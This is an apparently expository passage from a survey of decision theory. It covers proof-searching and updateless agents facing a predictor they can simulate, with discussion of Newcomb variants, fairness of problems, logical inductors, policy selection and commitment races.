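A proof that changed either of the first two answers would make ZFC inconsistent, because ZFC can prove what the agent does and receives. So the agent takes one box. Writing out the agent's run gives a proof of this in PA, so the predictor fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000.

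#### Agent simulates predictor

The second case exchanges the two searches. The predictor now has ZFC proofs of up to N symbols, and the agent has an oracle for all PA proofs. The lemma applies to the predictor, and ZFC can reason about its two possible guesses:

- **The predictor returns 1.** PA then proves that it returns 1, and so that two-boxing yields 1,001,000. PA does not prove this of one-boxing, because the agent would then take one box and get 1,000,000, and PA would have proved something false. The agent takes both boxes.
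- **The predictor returns 2.** PA then proves that it returns 2, and so that two-boxing yields 1,000. It proves no higher utility for either action, since the agent would act on that proof and make it false. It doesn't prove that one-boxing yields 1,000 either, because the box is empty. The agent again takes both boxes.

So ZFC proves that the agent takes both boxes. If N is large enough, the predictor finds this proof and leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. The proof holds whichever guess the predictor makes, so the predictor can use it without first knowing its own guess.

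| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, up to N symbols | PA, all proofs | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | PA, all proofs | ZFC, up to N symbols | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The two cases differ in both axioms and search, so the table doesn't show which difference causes the worse result. A short calculation, not in LaVictoire's post, separates their effects. Suppose the agent searches all proofs in some sound system that contains PA, possibly ZFC, and the predictor is any program that halts. The agent's system then proves what the predictor returns, and the argument about the two guesses still applies. The agent takes both boxes, so stronger axioms don't help an agent that already searches all proofs.

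Stronger axioms helped the agent that trusted its predictor, but it needed much less than ZFC. PA already proves that if the agent takes one box, then "A()=1" has a PA proof. The agent then only has to rule out the predictor finding a PA proof of "A()=2" first. The consistency of PA rules this out, so PA+1 would have been enough.

The predictor has more to gain from strong axioms. Suppose that in the second case it searches PA proofs instead of ZFC proofs. In any model where PA is inconsistent, the agent's first question gets the answer yes, so the agent takes one box. PA therefore does not prove that the agent takes both boxes, and the predictor uses its default. LaVictoire's predictor leaves the box empty by default, which happens to be correct because the agent does take both. A predictor that fills the box unless it proves two-boxing would fill it, and the agent would leave with $1,001,000.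 Stronger axioms therefore keep the predictor from predicting wrongly, whereas a longer search harms the agent.

### Two levels of oracle

LaVictoire also wrote up a version without length limits, based on an idea of Taylor's. It uses PA+Π₁ in place of the PA search. Taylor had suggested this system for predicting modal UDT. PA+Π₁ adds to PA all true Π₁ statements, which are those of the form "no number has property P" for a checkable P.

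Only a program with a halting oracle can list these axioms. Finding out whether a statement has a proof from them requires a second-level oracle, which can answer questions about programs that themselves use a halting oracle. In this version, one of the two programs has a second-level oracle for PA+Π₁, and the other has an ordinary provability oracle for ZFC.

The lemma now concerns any statement φ built from Π₁ statements with "and", "or" and "not". ZFC proves that φ is true if and only if PA+Π₁ proves φ. One direction again holds because ZFC proves that PA+Π₁ is sound. For the other, φ can be rewritten as a series of alternatives joined by "or", each made of Π₁ statements and negations of Π₁ statements joined by "and". If φ is true, at least one alternative is true. The Π₁ statements in that alternative are true, so they are axioms of PA+Π₁. Each negation in it means that some number has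 a checkable property, which PA can prove by checking that number. So PA+Π₁ proves the whole alternative, and therefore φ.

An agent with a ZFC oracle chooses based on the answers to a few questions of the form "does this statement have a proof?" The answer "no" is a Π₁ statement, and "yes" is its negation, so the lemma covers "A()=1". For the same reason, it covers statements about what a predictor with a ZFC oracle guesses.

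The results are the same as before. An agent with the ZFC oracle trusts a predictor with the second-level oracle, takes one box and gets $1,000,000. If they swap oracles, the agent proves what the predictor guesses and takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this using ZFC's proof that PA+Π₁ is sound, so the agent gets $1,000.

Nobody can build either oracle, and Slepnev's version, in which both programs have finite limits, is more realistic. But the oracles make it clear that whether the agent's power harms it depends on how powerful the predictor is. An agent with a ZFC oracle searches infinitely many proofs, and it does well here because it still cannot work out what the predictor will do. The same agent would take both boxes against a predictor that halts after a billion steps.

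### Whether two-boxing is a mistake

PA does not prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent that simulates its predictor has no assurance that the predictor reasons correctly. A commenter on LaVictoire's post noted that the same is true of Slepnev's version, and that two-boxing is arguably right in this case. If the agent doesn't trust the predictor, it has no reason to expect that the guess would have matched a different action.

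The commenter was still worried that the agent's proof system, PA, proves that one-boxing yields $0 but not that it yields $1,000,000. The $0 answer is wrong about what one-boxers get from this predictor. If a program always takes one box, there is a short ZFC proof of its action, so the predictor fills the box for it. PA's answer also doesn't fit an agent that is merely unsure about the predictor, which one would expect to prove neither statement, or an agent that has refuted one-boxing, which would prove both, one of them spuriously.

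The chicken rule doesn't remove the wrong answer. It isn't triggered, because PA has not refuted one-boxing, as the models in which PA is inconsistent show. The proof of "one-boxing yields $0" traces the predictor's run to its end to find the guess, without using the fact that the code the predictor examined is the agent's own.

In the world described by the theory of consequences for one-boxing, the predictor has therefore found a ZFC proof that the agent takes both boxes, but the agent takes one. This means ZFC has proved something false about a program. PA cannot rule this out, so the predictor's mistake counts as a consequence of one-boxing in PA.

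Giving the agent an axiom that the predictor's system is consistent doesn't work, because if each system proves the other consistent, both are inconsistent. A reader of *Example decision theory problem*, who thought the predictor's extra axiom gave it an unfair advantage, pointed this out. Suppose S proves that T is consistent, and T proves that S is consistent. S can prove that if S were inconsistent, T could verify the contradiction, and T would then be inconsistent too, since it also proves that S is consistent. Because S proves that T is consistent, S therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do. The same argument applies to T.

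An agent that has worked out what the predictor returns takes both boxes, whether the predictor's guess came from a proof or a default. The reader may be right to add that, without its advantage, a consistent predictor would find no proof of the agent's action, but this doesn't help the agent.

One can also judge the agent by its policy. Another LessWrong reader compared its position to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, since an agent that has simulated the predictor knows what both boxes contain. It then has four policies:

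| If the guess is one box | If the guess is both | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $1,000,000 or $1,000, since either guess would be correct |
| Take both | Take one | $1,001,000 or $0, since either guess would be wrong |

The last policy averages more than $1,000,000 only if the predictor fills the box with a probability above 1,000/1,001 for an agent that contradicts the guess. No sound system proves a guess that the agent then contradicts, so LaVictoire's predictor would never fill the box for this agent, and the agent would get $0. Against his predictor, no policy does better than taking one box whatever the guess. The proof-searching agent in effect follows the policy in the second row.

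This comparison makes a strong case that two-boxing is a mistake. When the agent takes both boxes, it has worked out the predictor's guess exactly and treats it as fixed. Distrust of ZFC could justify caution about the predictor, but this agent isn't being cautious. It might prove that relying on long proofs will leave it with only $1,000, as one reader suggested to Slepnev, but its decision rule doesn't let it ignore those proofs in response. Several proposals would have the agent choose a policy before it uses what it can prove.

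### Whether the problem is fair

By Fallenstein's theorem, a sound system cannot be too strong for a best-first search on a fair problem, where the payoff depends only on the action. Agent simulates predictor is not fair. A program that runs a very long calculation, ignores the result and takes one box gets nothing if the shortest ZFC proof of its action has more than N symbols, because the predictor then leaves the box empty. A program that immediately takes one box gets $1,000,000 for the same action.

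A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post concluded that the problem is ill-posed. In his scheme, a decision theory takes a description of the world and produces a strategy, a rule for what to do on each observation. The world receives only the strategy, so a predictor, which is part of the world, may examine the strategy but not the theory that produced it. He thought some such restriction was necessary because otherwise one could invent, for any decision theory, however silly, a problem that only that theory could win. One of his examples was a world that pays a dollar if the source code of the agent's decision theory is a prime number.

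Nesov replied that no general procedure can check whether a world obeys such a restriction, because a world program might contain a disguised copy of the agent, with every symbol renamed and several layers of emulated hardware around it. Agents also can't choose which world they live in. He did not think the prime-number world was a problem either. Every action has the same payoff there, so an agent can conclude that its choice doesn't matter.

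Slepnev accepted that the predictor looks inside the agent, but still thought the problem fair in a certain sense, because the predictor's guess is logically tied to the agent's decision. Even a stupid agent gets the million if it always takes one box, but not if it always takes both. He wanted a decision theory that does well on a class of problems wide enough to include this one, and admitted nobody had defined the class.

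The dispute resumed in January 2019, when a LessWrong user asked whether the problem is fair. He accepted the usual defence of Newcomb's problem, that the predictor responds only to what the agent decides and not to how it decides. But this defence seemed to fail for a predictor that can only foresee the choices of agents below a certain complexity.

Dai answered that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real problem, and that this one captures something about bargaining. He also doubted the value of a definition of fairness that excludes a problem that does not look impossible to solve. The questioner suspected that an agent could do well on such problems only by doing worse on others. Dai replied that if different theories do well on the two kinds of problem, an agent could work out which kind it faces and use the appropriate theory. This reply assumes that the agent can identify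 the problem without first proving too much about it, which the proof-searching agent has trouble doing.

Slepnev had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT, which he regarded as basically equivalent: single-player games drawn as decision trees, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. None of them consists of programs without oracles, and the agent simulates predictor problem doesn't translate into any of them. By then he had come to agree that the problem did not seem fair in spirit, and he called it an open question whether a better class exists.

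Taylor defended the problem by imagining a long series of such encounters. The predictor in each one is a logical inductor, the market of simple betting programs described earlier, and it has a record of all the previous encounters. If the agent consistently follows some policy, the predictor eventually learns it, whatever the agent's source code. The payoff then depends only on the policy, which makes the problem fair. But Taylor's predictor learns from the agent's past choices, while Drescher's has to predict a single choice by reasoning about the agent's design.

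Two of Dai's variants from 2010 show how easily the length of a computation can matter:

- **A time limit.** The predictor simulates the agent exactly for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and fills the box only if the simulation has chosen one box by then. The real agent has 10²⁰⁰ steps. An agent that uses all of them before taking one box gets nothing.
- **A million boxes.** The predictor has 10¹⁰⁰ steps and whatever shortcuts it can find. It puts $1,000,000 in every box except the one it expects the agent to choose. The agent has 10⁵⁰ steps more than the predictor and does not know the predictor's code. Here, the agent wants to be hard to predict.

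In both variants, the agent still chooses boxes, but its payoff depends on how it arrived at its choice. One respondent in 2019 thought the unfair problems are those with a perfect predictor, since no agent will ever meet one. By that standard, a predictor with limited resources is the fairer test. The strict definition of fairness explains why Fallenstein's theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent does well here, but it is a poor excuse for losing, because every real predictor has limits and the agent could have made its choice easy to predict.

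### Writing down numbers

Soares and Fallenstein describe a bargaining game with the same structure. A human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely, while the human cannot simulate the agent but knows that it predicts very well. Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev, though Dai later wrote that he could not find it in the post they cite and believed he had invented it himself.

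The human reasons that whatever number he writes, the agent will foresee it and write the best reply:

| Human writes | Agent's best reply | Human gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $3 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | Any number | $10 or $0 | $0 |

The other player writes 9, because if he wrote 10, the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0. The agent predicts the 9 and writes 1, so the player with less predictive power gets nine times as much as the agent.

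*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which LessWrong user Gram_Stone posted in 2015, shrinks the game to numbers from 0 to 3 that may add up to at most 3. Readers pointed out that this version is closer to Chicken than to a Prisoner's Dilemma, which it resembles if writing 1 is called "cooperating" and writing 2 "defecting". Defecting is not always better, because a player whose opponent writes 2 does best by writing 1.

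The weaker player does better by writing 2 than by writing 1 whenever the stronger player's probability *p* of predicting his number correctly is above one half. Suppose the stronger player writes the best reply to the number it predicts. If the weaker player writes 2, he gets $2 when the prediction is right and nothing when it is wrong, an average of 2*p* dollars. If he writes 1, he gets $1 either way.

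Some readers of Gram_Stone's post thought there was nothing new here. The outcome is the same if one player shows his number and leaves the room before the other has chosen. The economist Thomas Schelling had studied how bargainers gain by visibly giving up some of their options, and a player everyone can predict has in effect done this. Another reader said that a rock on the accelerator wins at Chicken against any intelligent driver, and someone else replied that the rock has the advantage only because it has nothing to lose.

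Unlike the rock, the human in the number game has something to lose and chooses 9 for a reason. He does not have to announce his number or commit to it, because the agent's own power lets it prove what he chooses before it replies.

One commenter argued that the human must also be a perfect predictor, because he foresees that the agent will write 1. Gram_Stone answered that the human only infers this from the agent's accuracy, and could not foresee the reply of an opponent who predicts badly. Slepnev added that his 2011 post makes this distinction mathematically precise. The human resembles the predictor in that post, which runs a short search but has an axiom about the agent's system. The agent gets its knowledge by running the other player's computation.

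The human has an advantage only if the agent bases its number on its prediction of his. If two people both write 9, each expecting the other to write a low number, they get nothing. If the human had reason to believe that the agent would write 5 no matter what it predicted, his best number would be 5.

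## Choosing a policy before the proofs are in

An agent that decided to one-box before it worked out the predictor's guess would get the million. Updateless decision theory is meant to produce such agents, but an agent using its proof-searching version updates on each theorem it finds, much as an ordinary agent updates on an observation.

### Theorems as observations

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that conditions on the coin refuses to pay, because it compares its options only in the branch where it has already lost the toss. A proof search seems to make the same mistake with theorems:

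1. UDT judges policies from the agent's starting point and keeps the possibilities that later information excludes.
2. A proof search holds every theorem it has found fixed while it compares actions.
3. Some theorems are about things that respond to the agent's policy, such as a predictor's guess.
4. A stronger system or a longer search finds more theorems.

On this argument, the more an agent can prove, the less updateless it is.

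Step 2 is exactly true. If S proves P, it also proves "A()=*a* implies P" for every action *a*, so every action's theory of consequences includes P. Once the agent has proved that the opaque box is empty, the box is empty in both of the worlds the agent compares, as if the agent had looked inside.

Step 3 is more open to dispute. A coin could have landed the other way, but the predictor is a fixed program examining a fixed agent, so its guess could not have been different. To reason as if the guess could differ, the agent must consider a possibility that its own axioms refute, and neither PA nor ZFC describes such possibilities. Even so, the argument depends only on the fact that predictors respond differently to agents with different policies.

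Additional theorems don't always do harm, even though step 4 is true. An agent that proves that PA is consistent accepts the cheque and gets 10 instead of 5, and its policy has no effect on whether PA is consistent. Fallenstein's theorem extends this to all fair problems. A theorem can do harm only if it settles something that depends on the policy. The chicken rule keeps the agent from proving one such thing, its own action, but not from proving the predictor's guess.

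The starting point is also unclear. If an agent has an oracle, its axioms already determine everything it will ever prove. One participant in a LessWrong discussion suggested that starting from PA is already too late, because an agent can learn from PA that a sentence is true. He thought an updateless agent might need a replacement for first-order logic, the logic in which PA and ZFC are written, but he had no idea what it would look like.

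An updateless agent need not avoid learning. Yudkowsky made this point in the comments on Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, where he described learning as reacting to new information in the way one's past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that the agent decides in advance whether a later action should depend on a given piece of information. Logical updatelessness applies this to logical facts. The agent may prove whatever it likes, but a policy chosen earlier determines what it does with the proofs.

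### Stopping early enough to be predicted

Nesov suggested that an agent facing a weak predictor could decide quickly, using a small part of its resources, so that the predictor has a chance to predict its choice. Slepnev studied this idea in the limited predictor problem, a general version of Dai's variant with a time limit, and gave Dai much of the credit. The predictor runs the agent for N steps and fills the opaque box only if the agent has chosen one box by then.

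Slepnev's 2011 agent solves this problem if N is large enough. Its oracle answers instantly, so its own program needs only a few steps. The agent can prove that the simulation will finish in time, and therefore that the guess will match its action.

Without an oracle, the search takes time, and the result depends on how N is written. Suppose N is a random 1,000-digit binary number with no shorter description. The predictor's code has to contain N, so the world program is at least about 1,000 bits long. Any proof about the world has to quote the program, so it is at least as long. An agent that tries proofs in order of length must go through about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates before it reaches one of that length, which takes more than N steps.

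The agent can succeed if N is enormous but easy to write down. Slepnev's agent tries longer and longer proofs, and can calculate an upper bound on the steps it will have taken when it acts on proofs of length L. It looks for statements such as "if A()=1 and A() halts within this many steps, then U()=1,000,000", so in effect it chooses its running time along with its action. If the bound is below N, the simulation finishes and the statement has a natural proof. In Slepnev's example, the bound grows doubly exponentially with L, so the agent succeeds when the predictor's code defines N with triple exponentials or something more compact.

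The idea also works for Drescher's predictor, which looks for proofs instead of running the agent, though the argument for this is not in Slepnev's post. Suppose a complete record of the agent's search fits within the predictor's limit on proof length. The predictor can then find a proof of whatever the agent does without an axiom that the agent's system is consistent. The agent can therefore safely have an axiom that the predictor's system is consistent, because the two systems no longer each assume the other's consistency. If the agent's search, though short, is long enough to use this axiom, the agent proves that the predictor's guess will match its action, takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

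The agent succeeds by giving up the extra power that made it stronger than the predictor. Someone also has to set the stopping point in advance. An agent that stops after a million steps may do well against this predictor but badly in a world where the shortest useful proof takes a billion steps.

### Proving the guess and ignoring it

The proof-searching agent would do better to keep searching and leave the harmful theorem out of its decision, but it has no rule for ignoring a theorem it has found.

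The reader who raised this with Slepnev proposed that a proof could use its own length as a premise. The agent and the predictor could both prove that long proofs lead to $1,000 or nothing, so the agent would choose a short proof that leads to $1,000,000. Slepnev wanted a theory that would do this automatically when needed, but his formalisation did not.

It is hard to say which theorems the agent should ignore. A rule of ignoring any theorem whose use lowers the payoff would still have the agent use a proof that the predictor expects one-boxing, because using it appears to raise the payoff by $1,000. Soto describes the general problem as a dilemma. If the procedure for selecting information depends on all the information, the agent has already let that information influence it. Otherwise, the agent is simply being updateless and has to choose the procedure before it knows much.

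### Nesov's diagonal step

Nesov tried to make the harmful theorem unprovable. He started from a finite version of the chicken rule, which he called a diagonal step. Suppose the natural proofs of the two utilities in Newcomb's problem have at most L symbols. The agent first checks all proofs up to a limit somewhat above 2L and contradicts any prediction of its own action. If a spurious utility for an action also had a proof of at most L symbols, that proof and the natural one could be combined, within the limit, to prove that the agent doesn't take the action. The agent would then take it, so a sound system can't prove the spurious utility that briefly, as in Slepnev's Lemma 2. This gives the same protection as the rule with an oracle, but the designer has to know L.

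Nesov assumed that the simulated predictor tries to prove that the agent will one-box, and expects two-boxing if it fails. He added a check that makes the agent take both boxes if M steps of its search prove that the predictor expects one-boxing. The predictor's proof would then be wrong, so if its proof system is sound, the agent cannot find out within M steps that the predictor expects one-boxing.

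Dai replied that neither he nor Slepnev understood how this would help. If the predictor returns "one box", a record of its run proves that it does, and the length of this proof is proportional to the predictor's running time. An agent that checks every proof up to that length will find the record, unless the checking causes the predictor to return something else. Nesov answered that M is very small compared with the agent's full capacity. The agent finds an early proof of how the predictor's guess depends on its action, and decides before it could have simulated the predictor.

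This answer works only for a small M, and then mainly because the agent decides early. If M is large enough to include the record of the predictor's run, Dai's objection succeeds. A sound predictor cannot return "one box" to an agent that would respond by taking both, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets at most $1,000.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

Alex Mennen replaced the proof search with reasoning under logical uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to statements the agent has neither proved nor refuted. His agent compares the expected utilities conditional on each action. If it thinks the predictor's stronger axioms are probably consistent, it should expect the predictor's guess to match its action, and so prefer to take one box.

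A commenter doubted that this agent always takes one box, because it might regard two-boxing as evidence that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent. Mennen conceded that he had no proof otherwise, and came to think the problem was more serious than he had first thought.

A rough calculation, not part of their exchange, shows what can go wrong. Let *q* be the probability that the agent takes both boxes and the predictor foresees it. Let *e* be the probability that the agent takes both boxes and the predictor wrongly expects one-boxing because its axioms are faulty. Given that the agent takes both, the opaque box is full with probability *e*/(*q* + *e*), so the conditional value of two-boxing is 1,000 + 1,000,000*e*/(*q* + *e*) dollars. This exceeds $1,000,000 when *e* is more than 999 times *q*. Both probabilities may be tiny, but if the agent becomes almost certain that it will take one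 box, *q* may shrink so much faster than *e* that the agent takes both boxes instead.

Mennen concluded that the agent seems to behave reasonably only if it does not trust itself too much. He thought this would be terrible for an agent that makes a series of decisions, since it must rely on its own later choices. He wanted to replace the conditional expectation with a proper counterfactual, but he didn't know how to define one.

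### Logical inductors and the missing prior

Later work mostly uses logical inductors, the markets of betting programs described earlier, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor introduced in 2016. Each mathematical statement has a stock that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The market prices are the inductor's beliefs, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. As the market runs, a separate process supplies it with proved statements. By definition, no trader with an efficient strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits. Prices therefore come to reflect any pattern that such a trader could exploit, often long before anyone has a proof. But this guarantee applies only in the long run, and early prices can be almost anything.

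An agent that acts on the latest prices still has trouble with predictors. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that gets a reward for taking the $10 and a much larger reward if a predictor, using the same market, expects it to take the $5. The agent occasionally tries an action at random to learn about both. The predictor does not foresee these trials, so its expectation does not depend on which note the agent tries. The agent learns that taking the $10 always increases its total reward, so it converges on taking the $10 almost every time and loses the larger reward.

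A second example in the post gives the agent a secret bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward R if a very powerful predictor, who does not know the bit, expects the agent would take the $5 on a 0. An agent that always takes the $10 averages $10. An agent that takes the $5 on a 0 and the $10 on a 1 averages 7.5 + R/2 dollars, which is more than $10 if R is above $5. But after seeing a 0, an agent that acts on its current beliefs has no reason to take the $5. The post compares this to poker, and to people who keep plausible deniability even when they have no secret to hide.

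An ordinary updateless agent would return to its beliefs from before it saw the bit and choose the better policy. A logical inductor has no such prior, because its prices do not come from updating an initial set of beliefs on evidence. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Garrabrant explains why this is hard to repair. The usual models of updatelessness assume the agent knows all of logic from the start, so it can choose a table of responses that its later selves follow without thinking. With logical uncertainty, the later selves know more logic and reason better. The early agent can't write down a response to everything they might prove, so it has to hand control to a more powerful program that it does not understand.

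Demski had tried to get around the missing prior in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017). He assumed a trustworthy formal system for logical counterfactuals, one that could prove what utility the agent would have achieved with another strategy. But proof-based agents lack such a system, as the five-and-ten problem shows.

### Policy selection

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski sets a more modest aim. The agent chooses its policy after running the market for a short time, and the policy then tells it how to use the prices from a longer run:

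```
def A(n):
    early  = market prices after f(n) steps    # f(n) is much smaller than n
    policy = the program with the highest expected utility according to early
    late   = market prices after n steps
    return policy(late)
```

Policies are programs here because a table of responses to every possible set of prices would be far too large. A policy can be as simple as "take the action with the highest expected utility according to the later prices", so the early stage can leave the whole decision to the later one. *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier post from 2017, suggests that an agent could gain a lot from policies that depend on only a few key beliefs.

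In LaVictoire's two cases, from *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, one program had stronger axioms and the other a longer search. Demski argues that this difference disappears for logical inductors, because one that runs long enough learns to trust stronger proof systems. He therefore lets the predictor run the market for longer than f(n) steps but for far fewer than n. The agent can still work out the guess before it acts, but by then it has chosen its policy, and the predictor has had time to find out which one. The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box:

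- **With a cutoff.** Suppose the predictor fills the box if it expects one-boxing with a probability of at least 95%. The agent chooses to take one box with a probability just above 95%, which is worth almost $50 more on average than always taking one box.
- **In proportion.** Suppose the predictor puts in $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability that the agent takes one box. Every percentage point of two-boxing then costs $10,000 and gains only $10, so the agent always takes one box.

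The agent also has to try out policies occasionally, which ensures that it learns to take the $10 note in the five-and-ten problem. The set of candidate policies has to grow with n so that it eventually includes the best one. If the set grows too fast, the policy with the highest estimate will often be one that the market overrates. Demski proposes enlarging the set slowly enough for traders to profit by betting against the top-rated policies, which corrects the estimates. He thinks some rate of growth probably works but does not prove it.

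### Too early or too late

Everything depends on the choice of f. With the simulated predictor, there are three possibilities:

| When the agent chooses its policy | What the early prices reflect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | Almost nothing reliable, including how the guess depends on the policy | Any policy, good or bad |
| In between | The predictor responds to the policy, but its guess is still open | One box, $1,000,000 |
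| Too late | The guess itself | Both boxes, $1,000 |

An agent that chooses a policy too early knows too little about consequences to guide its choice. It resembles a proof-searching agent whose system is too weak to prove what its actions lead to. An agent that chooses too late knows much more about consequences, but the guess is the same for every policy.

No single choice of f suits every problem. In counterfactual mugging with a logical coin instead of a tossed one, the agent pays only if it cannot compute the coin within f(n) steps. If f grows more slowly, the agent also pays when the coin is easier to compute, but it takes longer to reach sensible policies. In another of Demski's examples, a creator builds an agent only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. Planting them is bad for the agent, but not as bad as never existing, so it should plant them. It does so only if it doesn't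 yet know that it exists. If its initial axioms describe the agent itself, it may learn that it exists too soon for any choice of f to help.

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f. It also doesn't help on Troll Bridge, where he expects the agent to eventually find the argument for not crossing if f keeps growing. A commenter asked why the agent shouldn't use an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. This may improve some choices, but someone still has to choose the starting stage. The same commenter warned that an agent that ignores too much may give control to entities we do not think exist, while one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate.

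Demski nevertheless draws the broader conclusion that no single view of counterfactuals is correct. A designer can put different agents into a world and compare the results, but an agent inside the world sees only the way things are. The agent can recover most of the designer's view by going back to an early stage of its own reasoning, but each stage gives a different view. If he is right, it is a mistake to search for one true theory of what would follow from an action, though the agent still has to choose a stage.

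*Doubts about Updatelessness* reports growing doubt that anything better than this partial solution is possible. The doubts arose from counterfactual mugging with a digit of a mathematical constant, and from universal inductors, which are roughly logical inductors that never see any theorems. Universal inductors were an attempt to supply the missing prior, but according to *Two Major Obstacles*, they do not work for this purpose.

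### A race to commit first

Choosing early works well against a predictor that only responds, but the outcome is much less clear when the other player is also updateless. In the number game, each player gets the number it wrote if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. An agent might settle early on the policy "write 9, whatever I later learn about the other player". This works against an opponent that foresees it and adapts, but two agents with this policy both get nothing.

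Demski described the general problem in 2019. An updateless agent wants to fix its policy before the other player does, so that the other has to adapt, but it also wants to know how the other would respond to each policy. Two such agents end up in what he calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing a policy is harder than choosing an action, and choosing a policy about other policies is harder still, but the race leaves the agents less and less time to do it.

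He suspects that agents can coordinate only if they learn about each other, and gives an example from provability logic. In the calculation by levels, □P is true at a level if P is true at every lower level. If each level counts as one round of a repeated game, FairBot cooperates in the first round and keeps cooperating as long as its opponent always has. Two FairBots therefore cooperate through something like learning from earlier rounds, which an agent that ignores all logical information cannot do. But learning doesn't guarantee a good result, because repeated games have many stable outcomes, some of them bad for everyone.

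Soto argues that no rule can tell every agent when to let its action depend on what it learns about others. An agent that does this can choose the best response to them, but they may exploit it. Each agent has to weigh the benefit against the risk using its early beliefs, and agents with different early beliefs may commit to incompatible policies. He doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. As a Go player improves, it can beat a given human more easily, but not a copy of itself. Similarly, better reasoners discover new ways to cheat as well as new ways to cooperate.

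In one proposal for Chicken, each program first looks for a joint policy that both consider best overall. If they can't agree, each falls back on a policy that slightly penalises the other, so that the other gains by moving towards a deal. But the first step works only if their ideas of a good outcome are compatible.

A commenter on Soto's essay would end the race to commit early by having agents update on computations but not on observations. Thinking would then never leave an agent worse off by its own standards, and it would still pay in the original counterfactual mugging. The commenter accepted that such an agent would lose some logical versions of the problem. Against the simulated predictor, it would work out the predictor's guess, take both boxes and get $1,000. He thought it could bind itself by outside means in such cases, for example by building another agent. Soto answered that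 the agent would have to make this commitment before it had thought much, so the commitment might be a bad one. He also saw no guarantee that other agents would give up the advantages of committing early. Accepting the losses seems reasonable if simulated predictors are rare, but the proposal does not solve the problem.

### How far to trust an earlier self

UDT's main attraction is that an agent should have no reason to abandon it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves simple versions of this claim for agents that can rewrite parts of their own policy. For every policy that includes such rewriting, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the payoff depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so an agent that chooses a whole policy never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

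The simulated predictor violates this fairness condition, so a proof-searching agent that expects to face such a predictor has a reason to rewrite itself as a program that quickly takes one box.

Demski and colleagues also prove a result for the 2009 version of UDT, which chooses one action at a time. This agent can trust its later decisions without knowing what they will be, but it must value a later choice at least as highly as if it already knew which option was best. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. Both results leave logical uncertainty aside. Demski and colleagues call the prior of a logically uncertain agent "terrible", because a logical inductor's early beliefs are basically arbitrary.

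Ideally, a bad prior would matter less once better information arrives. A version of counterfactual mugging illustrates this. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees several practice tosses. On heads, the predictor asks for $10, and on tails it pays $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent should use the practice tosses as evidence exactly when the predictor does. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what it saw.

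The general rule comes from splitting a policy's expected utility into branches, one for each thing the agent might learn:

E(*u* | policy) = Σ P(*o* | policy) × E(*u* | policy, *o*)

The sum runs over the possible observations *o*. If an updateless agent's response in one branch barely affects the probabilities of the branches or the utilities in the others, the agent acts in that branch as if it had updated. Applied to logical facts, this condition would separate theorems that are safe to update on from those that are not. The probability that PA is consistent is the same whether the agent takes the cheque or the cash, so the agent can safely use a proof of consistency. But the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing depends heavily on the agent's policy, so the agent should not treat the predictor's guess as fixed.

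The agent can apply the rule only if its early beliefs already describe these dependencies correctly and it is clear what counts as a logical observation. Demski and colleagues propose treating the market's complete list of prices as the observation. But a sentence that states the whole list is longer than any sentence the market has priced so far. Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian Logical Induction extends the prices to such sentences, so that each change in the market becomes an ordinary update on the new list. His conditions alone are too weak, since they allow an agent to be certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. The paper conjectures that further conditions would yield a usable form of UDT.

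In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), Cole Wyeth doubts that an agent should rely so heavily on its early beliefs. An agent that updates can often recover from a bad prior, but an updateless agent keeps following the commitments that looked best under that prior. If the prior includes its logical beliefs, the agent may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Wyeth found no agreement among researchers on how far back an agent should go to choose its commitments. He allows that a carefully constructed prior might make nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is competent, which would achieve much of what Demski and colleagues want.

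Wyeth's alternative is an agent that uses everything it currently knows, including its mathematics, to choose a policy. He calls it Son of EDT because it starts out following evidential decision theory and then modifies itself. If it anticipates a simulated predictor before it has worked out the predictor's guess, it can commit to one-boxing and get the million. If it first thinks about such predictors after simulating one, it has no reason to commit. Wyeth admits that the agent may also have UDT's problem if it can rewrite itself from the moment of its creation, since it would then make its first commitments while it still knew almost nothing.
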